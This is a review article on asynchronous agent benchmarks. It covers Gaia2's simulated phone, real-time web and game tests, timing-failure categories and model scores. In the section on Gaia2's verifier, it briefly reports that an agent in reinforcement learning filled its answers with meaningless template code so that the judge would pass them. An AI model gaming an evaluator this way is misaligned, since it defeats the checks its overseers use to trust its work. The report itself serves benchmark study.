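# Asynchronous agent benchmarks and the failures that appear only when the environment keeps changing

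## What an asynchronous test is, and what a paused one hides

An asynchronous agent benchmark tests an AI agent while its environment keeps changing, or messages keep arriving, whatever the agent is doing. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by reading its surroundings and calling tools, clicking or typing. Most agent benchmarks are synchronous: their environment changes only when the agent acts, and it waits while the agent thinks. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a simulated phone whose clock keeps running, classifies most of the agent tests it reviews as synchronous, including SWE-bench (repairing bugs in real software projects) and WebArena (using copies of common kinds of website).

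A synchronous test can establish that an agent picks the right action for the screen in front of it, but not that the action will still be right, or still possible, when it takes effect several seconds later. In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 50 web and game tasks with the environment paused while the model was thinking and with it running. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks when the environment was paused, but only 14% and 24%, respectively, when it kept running.

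### The loop, and where the clock stops

An agent runs in a loop. The harness, the software around the model, takes an observation, such as a screenshot or a tool's output, and passes it to the model. The model generates reasoning text, sometimes thousands of tokens (word fragments), before it outputs an action. The harness carries out the action, takes a new observation and starts again.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, write out the two kinds of loop side by side. Call the state of the environment at step $t$ $s_t$, the action $a_t$, and the rule that produces the next state $T$. Both loops contain the line

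$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).$$

In the synchronous loop, the program calls the model, blocks until the model returns $a_t$, and then applies $T$. The state $s_t$ stays the same whether the model takes a second or an hour. In the real-time loop, the program starts the model, waits for a fixed interval $\Delta$, and then applies $T$ with the model's action if it is ready, or with an empty action if it isn't.

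Schneider and colleagues point out that the second loop becomes equivalent to the first when $\Delta$ is long enough. Whether a test is asynchronous in practice therefore depends on how fast the environment changes relative to the agent's speed, and a test that puts today's models under time pressure might put none on a faster model.

Computation time also limits how recent an agent's information can be. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot control, states that if the agent needs time $\delta$ to compute, its action at time $t$ cannot depend on anything observed after $t - \delta$. Every action in a changing environment therefore uses slightly old information. This is often harmless because nothing relevant changed during the delay.

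Some synchronous tests have to pause the environment while the agent thinks, and others don't. *VideoGameBench* (2025) found that models took so long to answer that the game had changed and the chosen action was out of date, so it added a variant that pauses the game while the model thinks. WebArena needs no pause because, although its websites are real, running applications, the agent is their only user and nothing happens while it thinks. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) points out that running on live software does not by itself determine how time passes in the task while the agent thinks. Of the 21 earlier benchmarks it compares for agents that work through a screen, seven use static data, nine run live software but alternate strictly between one observation and one action, and only five build in explicit timing.

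### Why benchmark builders stop it

Benchmark designers have good reasons to keep the environment from changing on its own. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built their own shop, forum, code-hosting site and content manager for *WebArena* because real sites block bots and change their content without warning, which spoils comparisons between systems over time. Their copies reset to the same starting state before a run, so the same actions lead to the same result. Grading is also simple, because a program can check whether the agent placed an order by looking for it in the shop's database, without tracking when anything happened.

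Pausing the environment while a model answers also keeps server speed from affecting the score. If the environment advances by the real time the model takes to answer, as in the harder setting of *Realtime-Bench*, the result depends partly on the machines that serve the model, and a model can fail a test it would otherwise pass because its provider's servers are busy.

For a lot of work, such as fixing a bug in a private copy of a program, pausing the environment doesn't make the test less realistic. Schneider and colleagues note that coding and most computer-use environments don't change unless someone acts on them.

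Builders who want a moving environment without the server noise can use simulated time, a clock that the test software keeps for itself. Tang and colleagues charge the agent for each token it generates. If it produces $n$ tokens before committing to an action, the action takes effect after

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa}$$

simulated seconds, with $\kappa = 64$ in their main experiments. A deliberation of 384 tokens thus costs 6 seconds on any server. On this clock Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash 34%, which is better than in real time and still far below 70%. Slow serving seems to account for some of the drop and the length of the thinking for more of it, though a different $\kappa$ would move the line.

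Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, had already used tokens as a clock in three games. They warn against using this clock to compare different models, because models split text into tokens differently. *OmniGameArena* (2026), another game benchmark, pauses the game during the model call, measures how long the model took and adds that delay to the game's clock before applying the action.

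### Three properties that often go under one name

"Asynchronous" covers three things, and a benchmark can have any one of them without the others.

An environment may change by itself. In one task from *EnvOS* (2026), a benchmark for computer-using agents, the agent books a clinic appointment through a web portal. A later booking request triggers an update to the session's record, without immediate notice. Because the change depends on the request rather than on elapsed time, an agent that takes an hour to respond encounters the same change as one that responds immediately. Checking the record again helps the agent, but responding faster doesn't.

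Some tests penalize the time an agent spends thinking. In MiniWoB++, an early collection of small browser tasks, the default reward shrinks as the seconds pass, even if nothing on the page moves. According to Chen and Wang, most later papers dropped this penalty and scored the tasks as pass or fail. *OmniGameArena* also has a task in which delay uses up a time budget. When delay is penalized in these ways, a quicker agent with the same judgement scores higher.

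Messages and results may also arrive during the work. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) inserts a user message partway through ordinary web tasks, which adds to the request, revises it or withdraws part of it. The message's timing depends on how many steps the agent has taken, and the websites themselves need not change. In *AsyncTool* (2026), the results of the agent's own tool calls arrive late and possibly out of order, and the agent is supposed to work on other tasks in the meantime. The main difficulty here is tracking which piece of work each arrival belongs to.

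Froger and colleagues combine all three, which makes the test realistic but its score harder to interpret. A faster model would help with the second property but do little for the other two, so the conclusions that can be drawn from a benchmark depend on which of the three it contains.

### One booking, four failures

Timing failures also differ from one another. Suppose an agent has to book the last free appointment at a clinic, which the web page lists for 15:00. The harness takes a screenshot every four seconds, starting at 0 s, but it gives the model only the first one and lets it finish reasoning without interruption. The agent commits to a click at 6 s, after which the click can't be cancelled. Because the connection is slow, the booking application receives the click at 9 s.

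Now suppose that at some point the clinic moves the free appointment to 16:00. The page then displays a notice for two seconds, but the list of appointments doesn't change until someone reloads the page.

Four moments matter: the environment changes, the change becomes observable (here, when a screenshot contains it), the agent commits to an action, and the application receives that action. The booking example is invented, but the four moments and the failure names follow Chen and Wang. In the last row, online booking closes while the appointment stays where it is.

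| Failure | Environment changes | Change becomes observable | Agent commits | Application receives the click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed event | 1 s | never (notice gone at 3 s) | 6 s | 9 s |
| Stale information | 3 s | 4 s | 6 s | 9 s |
| Invalidated action | 7 s | 8 s | 6 s | 9 s |
| Late action | 8 s (booking closes) | 0 s (closing time on the page) | 6 s | 9 s |

The latency, from the observation the agent used to the moment its action takes effect, is 9 seconds in every row.

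If the appointment moves at 1 s, the notice appears and disappears between two screenshots, and nothing the harness held at 6 s could have revealed it to the agent. The agent would also miss a change at 5 s, because that notice is gone before the screenshot at 8 s. Taking screenshots more often would fix both cases.

If the appointment moves at 3 s, the screenshot at 4 s shows the notice. The harness has this update two seconds before the agent commits, but the model finishes reasoning from the old screenshot. More screenshots wouldn't help in this case, because the agent has no way to bring new evidence into a decision already under way.

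If the move happens at 7 s, the agent was right when it committed. The next screenshot shows the move, but the click is already on its way. More care before 6 s would not have helped unless the agent could have predicted the move, though faster delivery of the click might have.

In the last row, the agent identifies the right appointment and could see the deadline from the start, but its click arrives a second after booking closes. It needed to think for less time or deliver the click sooner.

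The last two failures are less distinct than they look in the table. Chen and Wang describe a notification that vanishes between commitment and receipt as an invalidated action, but elsewhere they treat a click that arrives after a notification's time limit as late. It seems sensible to use "late" for a limit set in advance and "invalidated" for an unannounced change.

A paused test of the same four bookings holds the clock at 0 s until the click lands, so none of the four changes has happened yet. The appointment is still at 15:00, booking is still open, and the test records four successes. Those results are correct by the test's own standard, because the agent chose the right action for what it saw.

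With the clock running, all four attempts fail. The agent's developer can't tell from the zero pass rate whether the agent should take more screenshots, revise pending decisions, speed up delivery or stop thinking sooner. Latency doesn't help either, because it is the same in all four cases. Running each task both paused and unpaused helps narrow down the cause. If an agent passes a task reliably only when the clock is stopped, timing is the likely cause, but the developer still doesn't know which of the four changes to make.

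Many ordinary mistakes also lower the pass rate. Tang and colleagues had an AI judge review every failed run in their real-time setting and assign it one main cause. The judge attributed 41.0% of the 2,326 failures to timing in a broad sense, which included acting when the agent should have waited. It classed another 20.6% as incomplete runs and 15.8% as errors in clicking and other on-screen actions. The accuracy of these shares depends on the judge's reading of each run. The alternative is to record the four moments directly during the run, and none of the 21 earlier benchmarks in Chen and Wang's comparison distinguishes between the timing failures.

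### A live website is not the same thing

Several benchmarks send agents to real websites, which change on their own, but the problems they report are mostly with running and scoring the tests rather than with agents keeping up with the changes. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) lists location, time of day and temporary server changes as things that make runs harder to compare. *TimeWarp* (2026) cites updates that experimenters can't control, outdated answer keys, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out). *WebHarbor* (2026) adds regional restrictions and notes that tests on live sites rarely cover anything behind a login.

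A more basic problem for studying timing is that the tester doesn't know when a live site changes. Without that time, the second column of the booking table is blank, and the tester can't tell a missed event from an invalidated action. The site may also not change at all during the run. *TimeWarp* points out that meaningful changes to websites usually unfold over long periods, so an agent that spends ten minutes on a live shop may in effect be taking a synchronous test, even though the shop may differ when the test is repeated in another month.

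In a simulated environment that keeps changing, the tester can script a change, rerun it, and move it from 3 s to 7 s while everything else stays fixed. A task state can also trigger the change, instead of a clock. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a main agent keeps working while helper agents run and report back. The paper found the reports' natural arrival times hard to reproduce, so its software releases each report when the task reaches a predefined state.

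This makes the test less realistic. *WebHarbor* warns that copies of websites can look right and still lack correct search, booking or payment logic. A script also times the change to disrupt the agent. If an agent fails 70% of such tasks, that is evidence about how it copes when a record changes in the middle of a decision, but it is very little evidence about how often records change that way. Measuring that would require counting such changes on real services.

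## Gaia2: a simulated phone whose clock runs while the agent thinks

Gaia2 gives an agent control of a simulated phone. While the agent works, friends answer emails, rides are cancelled and products come back into stock, all scripted in advance by human annotators. The phone's clock normally runs while the model generates text, but Froger and colleagues also ran the timed tasks as if generation took no time. Comparing the two settings gives an estimate of how many failures come from slow thinking.

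### How the simulator works

Meta built Gaia2 on its own open-source simulator, Agents Research Environments (ARE), and released the two together in September 2025. An ARE environment is a set of apps with a clock and some rules. Each app keeps its own data and offers tools, such as the email app's tools for searching, sending and deleting emails. The app's developer marks a tool as "read" if it only retrieves data and as "write" if it changes data.

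Everything that happens in Gaia2 is an event, whether a tool call by the agent, a message from the user or a change the simulator makes by itself. The writer of a scenario can schedule an event at a fixed time or at some delay after other events. These dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no event can depend on itself, even indirectly. An event can happen only after everything it depends on has happened. For example, the writer can schedule a friend's reply for one minute after the agent's email, and the reply never arrives if the agent doesn't send that email.

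The agent learns about events only through notifications and the output of its own tool calls. The experimenter chooses which events trigger a notification. By default, Gaia2 notifies the agent of new emails and messages, cancelled rides and orders, and calendar changes made by other people. It does not notify the agent when a new flat appears in the rental app, for example, but the agent can still find the flat by checking the app.

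The harness calls the model once per step, and the model returns one tool call. Just before each call, the harness adds any queued notifications to the model's input. An email that arrives while the model is reasoning stays in the queue until the next step. The agent in the clinic example had the same problem when it finished reasoning from an old screenshot.

If the model takes 40 seconds to decide on a step, 40 seconds pass on the phone, and any events scheduled for that time occur. The agent can also call a tool that waits for a set period or until the next notification. During a wait, the simulator jumps from one event to the next, so a three-minute wait takes very little real time.

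### What the benchmark contains

The phone has 12 apps with 101 tools between them. It comes in ten versions, each filled with the contacts, conversations, appointments and files of a different fictional user. Each version holds between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, not counting the files.

Annotators wrote 800 core scenarios, 160 for each of five splits. Froger and colleagues then added 320 more by altering the environment in a sample of 160 of these in two ways.

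| Split | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order, such as adding a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger |
| Search | Gather facts from several apps, such as which city most of the user's friends live in |
| Ambiguity | Notice that a request is impossible or unclear, and report it |
| Adaptability | Revise the work when something changes as a result of an earlier action |
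| Time | Act at the right moment, or soon after an event |
| Noise (altered) | Complete core tasks while tools fail at random and irrelevant messages arrive |
| Agent2Agent (altered) | Complete core tasks by giving instructions to other agents that control the apps |

Only the Time, Adaptability and Noise splits depend on events outside the agent's control. None of the three requires expert knowledge. Froger and colleagues report that an average human annotator can solve every task in the benchmark, but more slowly than any of the models, partly because people had to use ARE's own interface.

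### Ordering the cab

In one of the Time tasks, the user asks the agent to message each colleague they are meeting today and find out who is supposed to order the cab. If nobody has replied after three minutes, the agent should order one itself.

The agent first has to read the calendar, work out which colleagues the user means and message each of them in the Chats app. Then it has to wait, though it can ask to be woken by the next notification. If a colleague answers, it no longer needs to order by default. Annotators also put distracting events into Time scenarios. If an unrelated message wakes the agent after 70 seconds, for example, it should wait the remaining 110 seconds rather than another three minutes.

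The order has to take effect between 5 seconds before the scheduled moment and 25 seconds after it. If the three minutes count from the last message to a colleague, the agent can order between 2:55 and 3:25. An agent that waits for exactly 180 seconds then has 25 seconds to generate its order. If it needs 40, it orders the right cab at 3:40 and fails because the action is late. It could set itself to wake at 2:30 instead, but only if it knows roughly how long it takes to generate the order.

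When the user asks for something "immediately", the reference solution schedules it 2 seconds after the event, so the agent has up to 27 seconds to act. That is plenty for a person but can be tight for a model that reasons at length before every tool call. Every Time scenario fits into five minutes.

*ARE* (2025), the first version of the Gaia2 paper, stresses that the agent in these tasks has to start the action itself, at a given time or in response to an event, rather than just set an alert.

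### How the verifier grades a run

ARE's verifier compares the agent's write actions with a reference solution, the shortest sequence of writes that completes the task. It ignores read actions, so browsing costs the agent only time. It first checks that the agent used each write tool the same number of times as the reference solution. Then it tries to match every reference action to one of the agent's actions, using four tests:

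- Consistency: the two actions must do the same thing. Fields such as the ID of an email have to match exactly, while a language model judges whether two pieces of free text are equivalent.
- Causality: if one action depends on another, the agent must have done them in that order. Independent actions can come in any order.
- Timing: if the reference solution schedules an action more than a second after the one before it, the agent's action has to fall inside the window.
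- Completeness: every reference action needs a match, or the run fails.

Froger and colleagues tested this procedure on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. Its agreement with the labels was 0.98, against 0.72 for a language model that received all the actions and criteria at once. The model on its own was too lenient, as only 53% of the runs it passed were real successes, compared with 99% for the procedure.

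The language model judge inside the verifier can still be fooled. During reinforcement learning with the verifier, an agent learned to fill its answers with meaningless template code, which the judge accepted. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

The verifier may reject work that a user would be happy with. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which adapts many agent benchmarks to run on common software, reports that Gaia2's reference solutions pass in all 800 scenarios. Every scenario can therefore be passed, but the verifier might still reject a different solution that is just as good. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) had three linguists read agents' runs for *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a translation of the benchmark into ten languages. They found that counting actions penalizes an agent for harmless corrections of its own mistakes, even when it ends in the right state.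 Froger and colleagues defend the strictness because it distinguishes an agent that puts an event in the wrong place and then fixes it from one that gets it right the first time. That difference matters if the wrong version has already reached other people's calendars, but probably doesn't for a private note.

### What happens when thinking is free

Froger and colleagues ran all the models in the same harness, three times per scenario, and the simulated clock kept running while a model generated its output. The scores are pass@1, the percentage of tasks solved on a single attempt. The overall score is the average of all seven splits. "Minimal", "low" and "high" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons before answering.

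| Model | Overall | Execution | Adaptability | Noise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 18.2 | 31.9 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 34.6 | 52.7 | 30.2 | 28.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 42.1 | 69.2 | 40.4 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8 | 57.9 | 38.1 | 27.7 | 8.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 37.8 | 62.1 | 42.1 | 31.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 39.2 | 17.5 | 20.4 | 7.3 |

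GPT-5 (high) had the best overall score but completed none of the Time scenarios. When generation was counted as instant, it completed 34.4% of them, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The tasks, tools and verifier were the same in both settings, so the time spent generating explains the differences.

GPT-5 (high) still failed 65.6% of the Time scenarios when its thinking took no simulated time, and Claude failed 73.3%. Faster servers alone wouldn't fix these failures, because the delay from thinking had already been removed. Some are probably ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 (high) also failed 30.8% of the Execution scenarios, which test long sequences of changes rather than timing, and Time tasks involve the same kind of searching and editing. Others may come from waiting for the wrong interval, losing count in a repeated task or reacting to a distraction. The pass rates don't separate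 these causes, and subtracting the Execution failures from the Time failures wouldn't separate them either, because the two splits contain different tasks.

The three GPT-5 rows are the clearest evidence that long reasoning hurts on timed tasks. As GPT-5 reasoned more, its Execution score more than doubled and its Time score fell from 5.2% to zero. Froger and colleagues conclude that agents need to think briefly on routine steps and save longer reasoning for the hard ones. But the two Claude rows show no such trade-off. The Thinking version did slightly better on Execution and about the same on Time. It generates more tokens at each step but takes fewer steps, which may be why the extra reasoning didn't lower its Time score.

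The harness may have slowed GPT-5 unnecessarily. It discarded every model's reasoning after each step so that all models ran under the same conditions. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit models like GPT-5 that reason between tool calls. Without its earlier reasoning, a model may have to work out parts of the plan again while the clock runs.

### Adaptability and Noise

More reasoning raised GPT-5's score on Adaptability from 19.2% at the minimal setting to 40.4% at the high one. Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking scored 42.1%, which is within the margin of error of GPT-5 (high). Slow models did well because of how the split is designed. The agent does the first part of the task and reports to the user, and something changes only after that, as a result of what the agent did. The agent has to notice the change and respond correctly, but it isn't under time pressure.

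In one scenario, the agent puts items for a party into a shopping cart, creates the calendar event, asks a friend, Kaida, to confirm, and reports back. A second later, Kaida replies that she wants only the items under $13 and the party on a Saturday. An email from someone else also arrives as a distraction. The agent should remove the expensive items, move the party and check out. Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) ran this scenario in *SCLATE*, Apple's system for running agents through long simulated periods. Only three of the 15 combinations of model and harness they tried passed.

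An agent can fail an Adaptability run before it has any change to handle. In Froger and colleagues' set-up, the verifier grades each turn when the agent reports to the user, and the scenario continues only if that turn was correct. An agent that puts the wrong item in the cart never hears from Kaida. If GPT-5 (high) got through the first part as often as it passed Execution tasks (69.2%), its final score of 40.4% would mean that it handled the change in about 58% of the runs that got that far. This is a rough estimate because the 69.2% comes from a different set of tasks, but it suggests that a good part of the failures happen before anything has changed.

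The Noise scores are harder to interpret, because the split combines irrelevant messages with tools that fail at random or change how they must be called. GPT-5 (high) led with 35.4%. Froger and colleagues also varied the amount of noise for Claude 4 Sonnet on the 160-scenario sample. It scored 31.2% with no noise, 35.0% at the low level, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the high level. The small rise at the low level is probably chance, since Claude's two reported scores at the default level (23.8% here and 27.7% in the main results) differ by about as much. The fall to 8.1% is much too large to be chance, so heavy noise does hurt performance, but the results don't show whether the irrelevant messages or the unreliable tools caused the fall.

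### Does the score measure the model or its surroundings?

Server speed affects the Time scores, as it does in the real-time setting of *Realtime-Bench*. Froger and colleagues limit the effect much as *OmniGameArena* does, by pausing the simulation during a model call and then advancing the clock by the generation time. Outages and rate limits therefore don't distort the result, but a slow server still leaves the agent less time. The 0.0% applies to GPT-5 (high) as it was available in 2025, and the same model on faster hardware might have met some of the deadlines. The instant setting avoids this problem, as a token-based clock would, so the 34.4% measures the model better than the 0.0% does.

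The harness may also cause some of the failures in Time scenarios. Some of these scenarios require several actions within a narrow window, and a harness that allows one tool call per step can't issue them together. If an agent has to message four people at 2:00 and each step takes ten seconds, the fourth message goes out about 40 seconds late, even if the agent planned well.

Froger and colleagues replied with a second harness that lets the model make several tool calls in one step. On Time, Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 9.5%, and GPT-5 (minimal) from 5.2% to 6.7%. GPT-5 (low) finished its Time scenarios 207 seconds sooner on average, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%, though it had too few successes with either harness for the difference to mean much. The models' ranking did not change. They conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' abilities, such as planning over time, rather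 than the harness.

The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that letting the model batch its tool calls doesn't help much. Froger and colleagues base their argument partly on the new scores still being far below those in the instant setting. But that setting changes only how long generation takes, so the gap is evidence of latency, not poor planning. Batching also doesn't let an agent respond to an email while it is thinking about something else. A fast second model that monitors notifications might, but the experiment didn't include one.

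*A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found something similar with a different kind of parallelism. On the small Gaia2 sample, its method cut DeepSeek-v3.2's average run time from 681 seconds to 244, but accuracy stayed at about 7%. Most tasks in that sample don't test timing, so running faster could do little to improve accuracy.

*Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), the launch post on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, suggests specialized tools as another remedy. An agent could prepare the cab order and hand it to a scheduler that places it at 3:00 unless a colleague replies. The order would go out on time however slowly the model thinks. This would also make the test easier in a way that the design in *ARE* seems meant to avoid, but a company building an assistant has no reason to care about that.

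### Where scores stand in 2026

In October 2026, Jung and colleagues ran five models on all 800 core scenarios, with the simulated clock running while the models generated output. They used three harnesses that people also use for real work: Claude Code, Codex and Hermes. The highest Time score was 34.4% and the highest Adaptability score was 37.5%. The table shows the two models that reached these scores.

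| Model | Harness | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 81.9 | 37.5 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Hermes | 73.8 | 26.9 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Codex | 78.1 | 28.8 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-Flash-Vision | Claude Code | 80.0 | 28.1 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-Flash-Vision | Hermes | 76.9 | 30.6 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-Flash-Vision | Codex | 86.9 | 33.1 | 34.4 |

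Time scores are no longer close to zero, but they are still far below Execution scores for every model and harness that Jung and colleagues tried. The harness also matters a great deal. With Codex, Claude Sonnet 5 got its worst Time score, about half its score with other harnesses, while DeepSeek-Flash-Vision got its best. Jung and colleagues caution that the scores partly reflect the latency of each harness and of the servers behind each model. They didn't report results for an instant setting, so these failures can't be split as GPT-5's can.

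Part of the improvement since 2025 may come from a change in grading. Jung and colleagues found that the command-line version of Gaia2 graded a turn at the agent's first message to the user and then ended the run. If an agent in a single-turn Time task said "I've messaged your colleagues and will order a cab if nobody answers", its run ended before the three minutes were up. With their Hermes agent, every Time run failed this way, including runs in which the agent would have acted on time. They removed the early stop and graded whole runs.

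The 2025 results can't have been affected as much, since several models scored above zero. But the original harness also ends a turn when the agent writes to the user, so some models may also have lost points by sending progress reports. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains agents on Gaia2, changed the instructions to clarify when to report to the user and how to wait for notifications.

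Stronger models do better on Adaptability than Jung and colleagues' table suggests, though it is hard to say by how much. In August 2026, Caciolai and colleagues reported English Adaptability scores of 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 58.8% for GPT-5.4. These are pass@3 scores, which count a scenario as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so Claude Opus 4.7's average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 25.2% to 75.6%. Caciolai and colleagues also used a different harness and left out Time and Noise.

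Jung and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on another benchmark but not on Gaia2. The 34.4% is therefore the best Time score among five models in one set of experiments, and a larger or faster model may already have scored higher.

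## Real-time games: the cost of thinking too long

GPT-5 (high) completed none of Gaia2's timed tasks, although each contains only a few deadlines. Every move in an action game has a deadline, and an experimenter can change only the game's speed. This makes games useful for measuring both the benefit of thinking longer and the harm of acting later.

### Three games that move without the player

Wen and colleagues built Real-Time Reasoning Gym from simple versions of three games. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, it steers a growing snake towards apples that vanish after a fixed number of steps, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall, an obstacle or itself. In Overcooked, it makes onion soup with a second cook controlled by a script. Each game lasts at most 100 steps.

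All three games advance at a fixed rate and apply a default action when the agent hasn't answered in time. In Freeway and Snake the player keeps moving in the same direction, which can be fatal in Snake. In Overcooked the cook stands still.

The scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best result any agent got in that game. A score of 0.9 means the agent came close to the best play in the experiments, which may fall short of perfect play.

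### Tokens as a clock

The Gym's clock counts tokens, like the simulated clock in *Realtime-Bench*. The time an answer takes is its number of tokens multiplied by the time per token, and the game advances one step after every fixed number of tokens.

Suppose a game of Snake advances one step every 8,000 tokens and the agent needs 20,000 tokens to plan. The game applies the default action at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The plan is ready at 20,000, and its first move takes effect at 24,000. By then the snake is two squares past the position the plan starts from.

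On the DeepSeek servers that Wen and colleagues used, a token took about 0.047 seconds, so 8,000 tokens took a little over six minutes. Snake at one square every six minutes is hard for these agents because the models reason for so long before they move, not because the game requires quick reflexes.

Wen and colleagues tested the agents at three difficulty levels and four speeds, from 32,000 tokens per step at the slowest to 4,000 at the fastest. Harder levels had longer crossings, more obstacles or a longer kitchen counter. They varied difficulty with speed fixed at 8,000 tokens per step, and speed with difficulty fixed at medium. They ran each agent 32 times in each setting, four times on each of eight versions of the game.

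### Fast, slow, and both at once

The reactive agent uses DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and picks one move per step. The planning agent uses DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to write a sequence of moves, and follows that sequence before reasoning again. AgileThinker runs both models in parallel. R1 reasons without interruption, and towards the end of each step V3 reads the current state and R1's output so far, then picks the move.

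The reactive agent's average score falls from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's falls from 0.88 to 0.50. The averages at medium difficulty show that speed hurts the planning agent instead.

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

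The planning agent's score drops sharply when the game runs twice as fast, which leaves it 8,000 tokens per step instead of 16,000. A test at 16,000 alone would have given little sign of this drop.

Wen and colleagues say that AgileThinker consistently beats the other agents, but their detailed results show exceptions. In Snake, at 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent scores 0.48 and AgileThinker 0.42. At 32,000 tokens, the planning agent scores 0.96 and AgileThinker 0.83. On hard games at the fastest speed, with the newer model DeepSeek-V3.2, the reactive agent slightly outscores AgileThinker in Freeway and Overcooked. Combining the reactive and planning models seems to help most at intermediate speeds, when the planner has time to write something useful but not to finish.

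AgileThinker also has more computing power because it runs two models at once. When the two had to share limited throughput, its score fell from 0.84 to 0.72 in Freeway and from 0.92 to 0.85 in Overcooked, but rose slightly in Snake. It kept most of its advantage over the single models.

Cutting the reasoning model off when its time runs out is a simpler remedy, but it failed badly. R1 with a 4,000-token limit averaged 0.01 because it rarely reached a usable move before the cutoff. R1 did better when it wrote a short program to choose the moves. These programs scored 0.94 at the slowest speed in Freeway, where a program can search all the possible crossings. They never scored above 0.25 in Snake, where they looked only a few moves ahead.

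### A good plan for a snake that has moved

Wen and colleagues trace one Snake game in which the planning agent starts reasoning at step 1. It is still reasoning at step 3, so the game keeps applying the default action, which moves the snake left. R1 correctly predicts that eating the nearest apple now would lead to a crash and that the apple will last long enough to eat later. But the finished plan is based on the snake's position at step 1, so following it drives the snake into a wall.

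Suppose the snake has three free squares to its left, and the agent plans to move left, left, then up. If the snake starts at once, it turns with a square to spare. If it makes two default moves to the left while the agent is still planning, only one free square remains, and the second "left" in the plan runs it into the wall.

The agent crashed because its plan relied on stale information about the snake's position. It could have avoided the crash by checking the position before carrying out the plan, even without thinking any faster.

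The reactive agent sees the current position but goes for the nearest apple and crashes three steps later. In AgileThinker, V3 combines the current position with R1's unfinished reasoning about the trap and turns upward, towards a safer apple. The positions in R1's reasoning are out of date by then, but the trap it describes is still there.

### Do tokens match real time?

Across all their runs, Wen and colleagues found that the time taken rose almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens generated ($R^2 = 0.9986$). They then ran the games on a real clock, with one step every six minutes. In all three games, AgileThinker came first, the reactive agent second and the planning agent last, as in the runs that measured time in tokens.

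Individual scores matched less well. The reactive agent scored 0.57 in Overcooked on the real clock but 0.38 in the token runs at medium difficulty. The check also covers only one provider at one speed. It supports using tokens to rank these three designs, but gives less reason to trust the exact scores.

A token clock leaves out the time a model needs to read its input. This hardly matters for a model that writes thousands of tokens, but it matters a great deal for one that writes almost none.

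### The paused winner loses the live game

In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several "decision models", which score a list of possible actions instead of writing out an answer. Some of these models report no output tokens, so a clock based on output tokens would record no delay, although they take roughly 0.3 to 0.8 seconds on average. Pan and colleagues therefore used real time.

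RealtimeBench, which is different from Tang and colleagues' *Realtime-Bench*, has 180 tasks across six games: Mario, Snake, Tetris, Temple (running and dodging), River (steering and shooting) and Bird (flapping through gaps). The agent gets a text description of the game and a list of legal actions, and its last action stays in effect while it thinks. A score of 100 means reaching a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

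Pan and colleagues ran two models on the same 60 test tasks, both with the game paused during each response and with it running. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, takes 19 seconds per response on average, while Jev, a decision model, takes half a second.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | Jev, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
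| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Temple | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |

GPT-6.1-sol wins five of the six games when they pause, but Jev wins all six when they run. Anyone who used the paused scores to choose between these two models for live play would have picked the wrong one. Pan and colleagues ran the paused comparison on only these two models, so it is unclear whether paused scores would also be a poor guide to choosing between models of similar speed.

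GPT-6.1-sol's live scores are a very weak measure of its judgement. In Snake, its typical response takes 14 seconds, during which the snake moves 21 squares. It scored 0.1, which is equivalent to eating one piece of food in ten games.

Jev's drop in Snake is more surprising, because it usually answers within half the time the snake needs to move one square. A likely reason is that a game has hundreds of moves and a single slow answer can end it, even if the agent's average response time is good. In one run, turning left was safe when the model observed the board, but the response took 824 milliseconds and the snake moves every 667 milliseconds. The snake had already moved down one square by the time it turned, and it ran into a deadly decoy.

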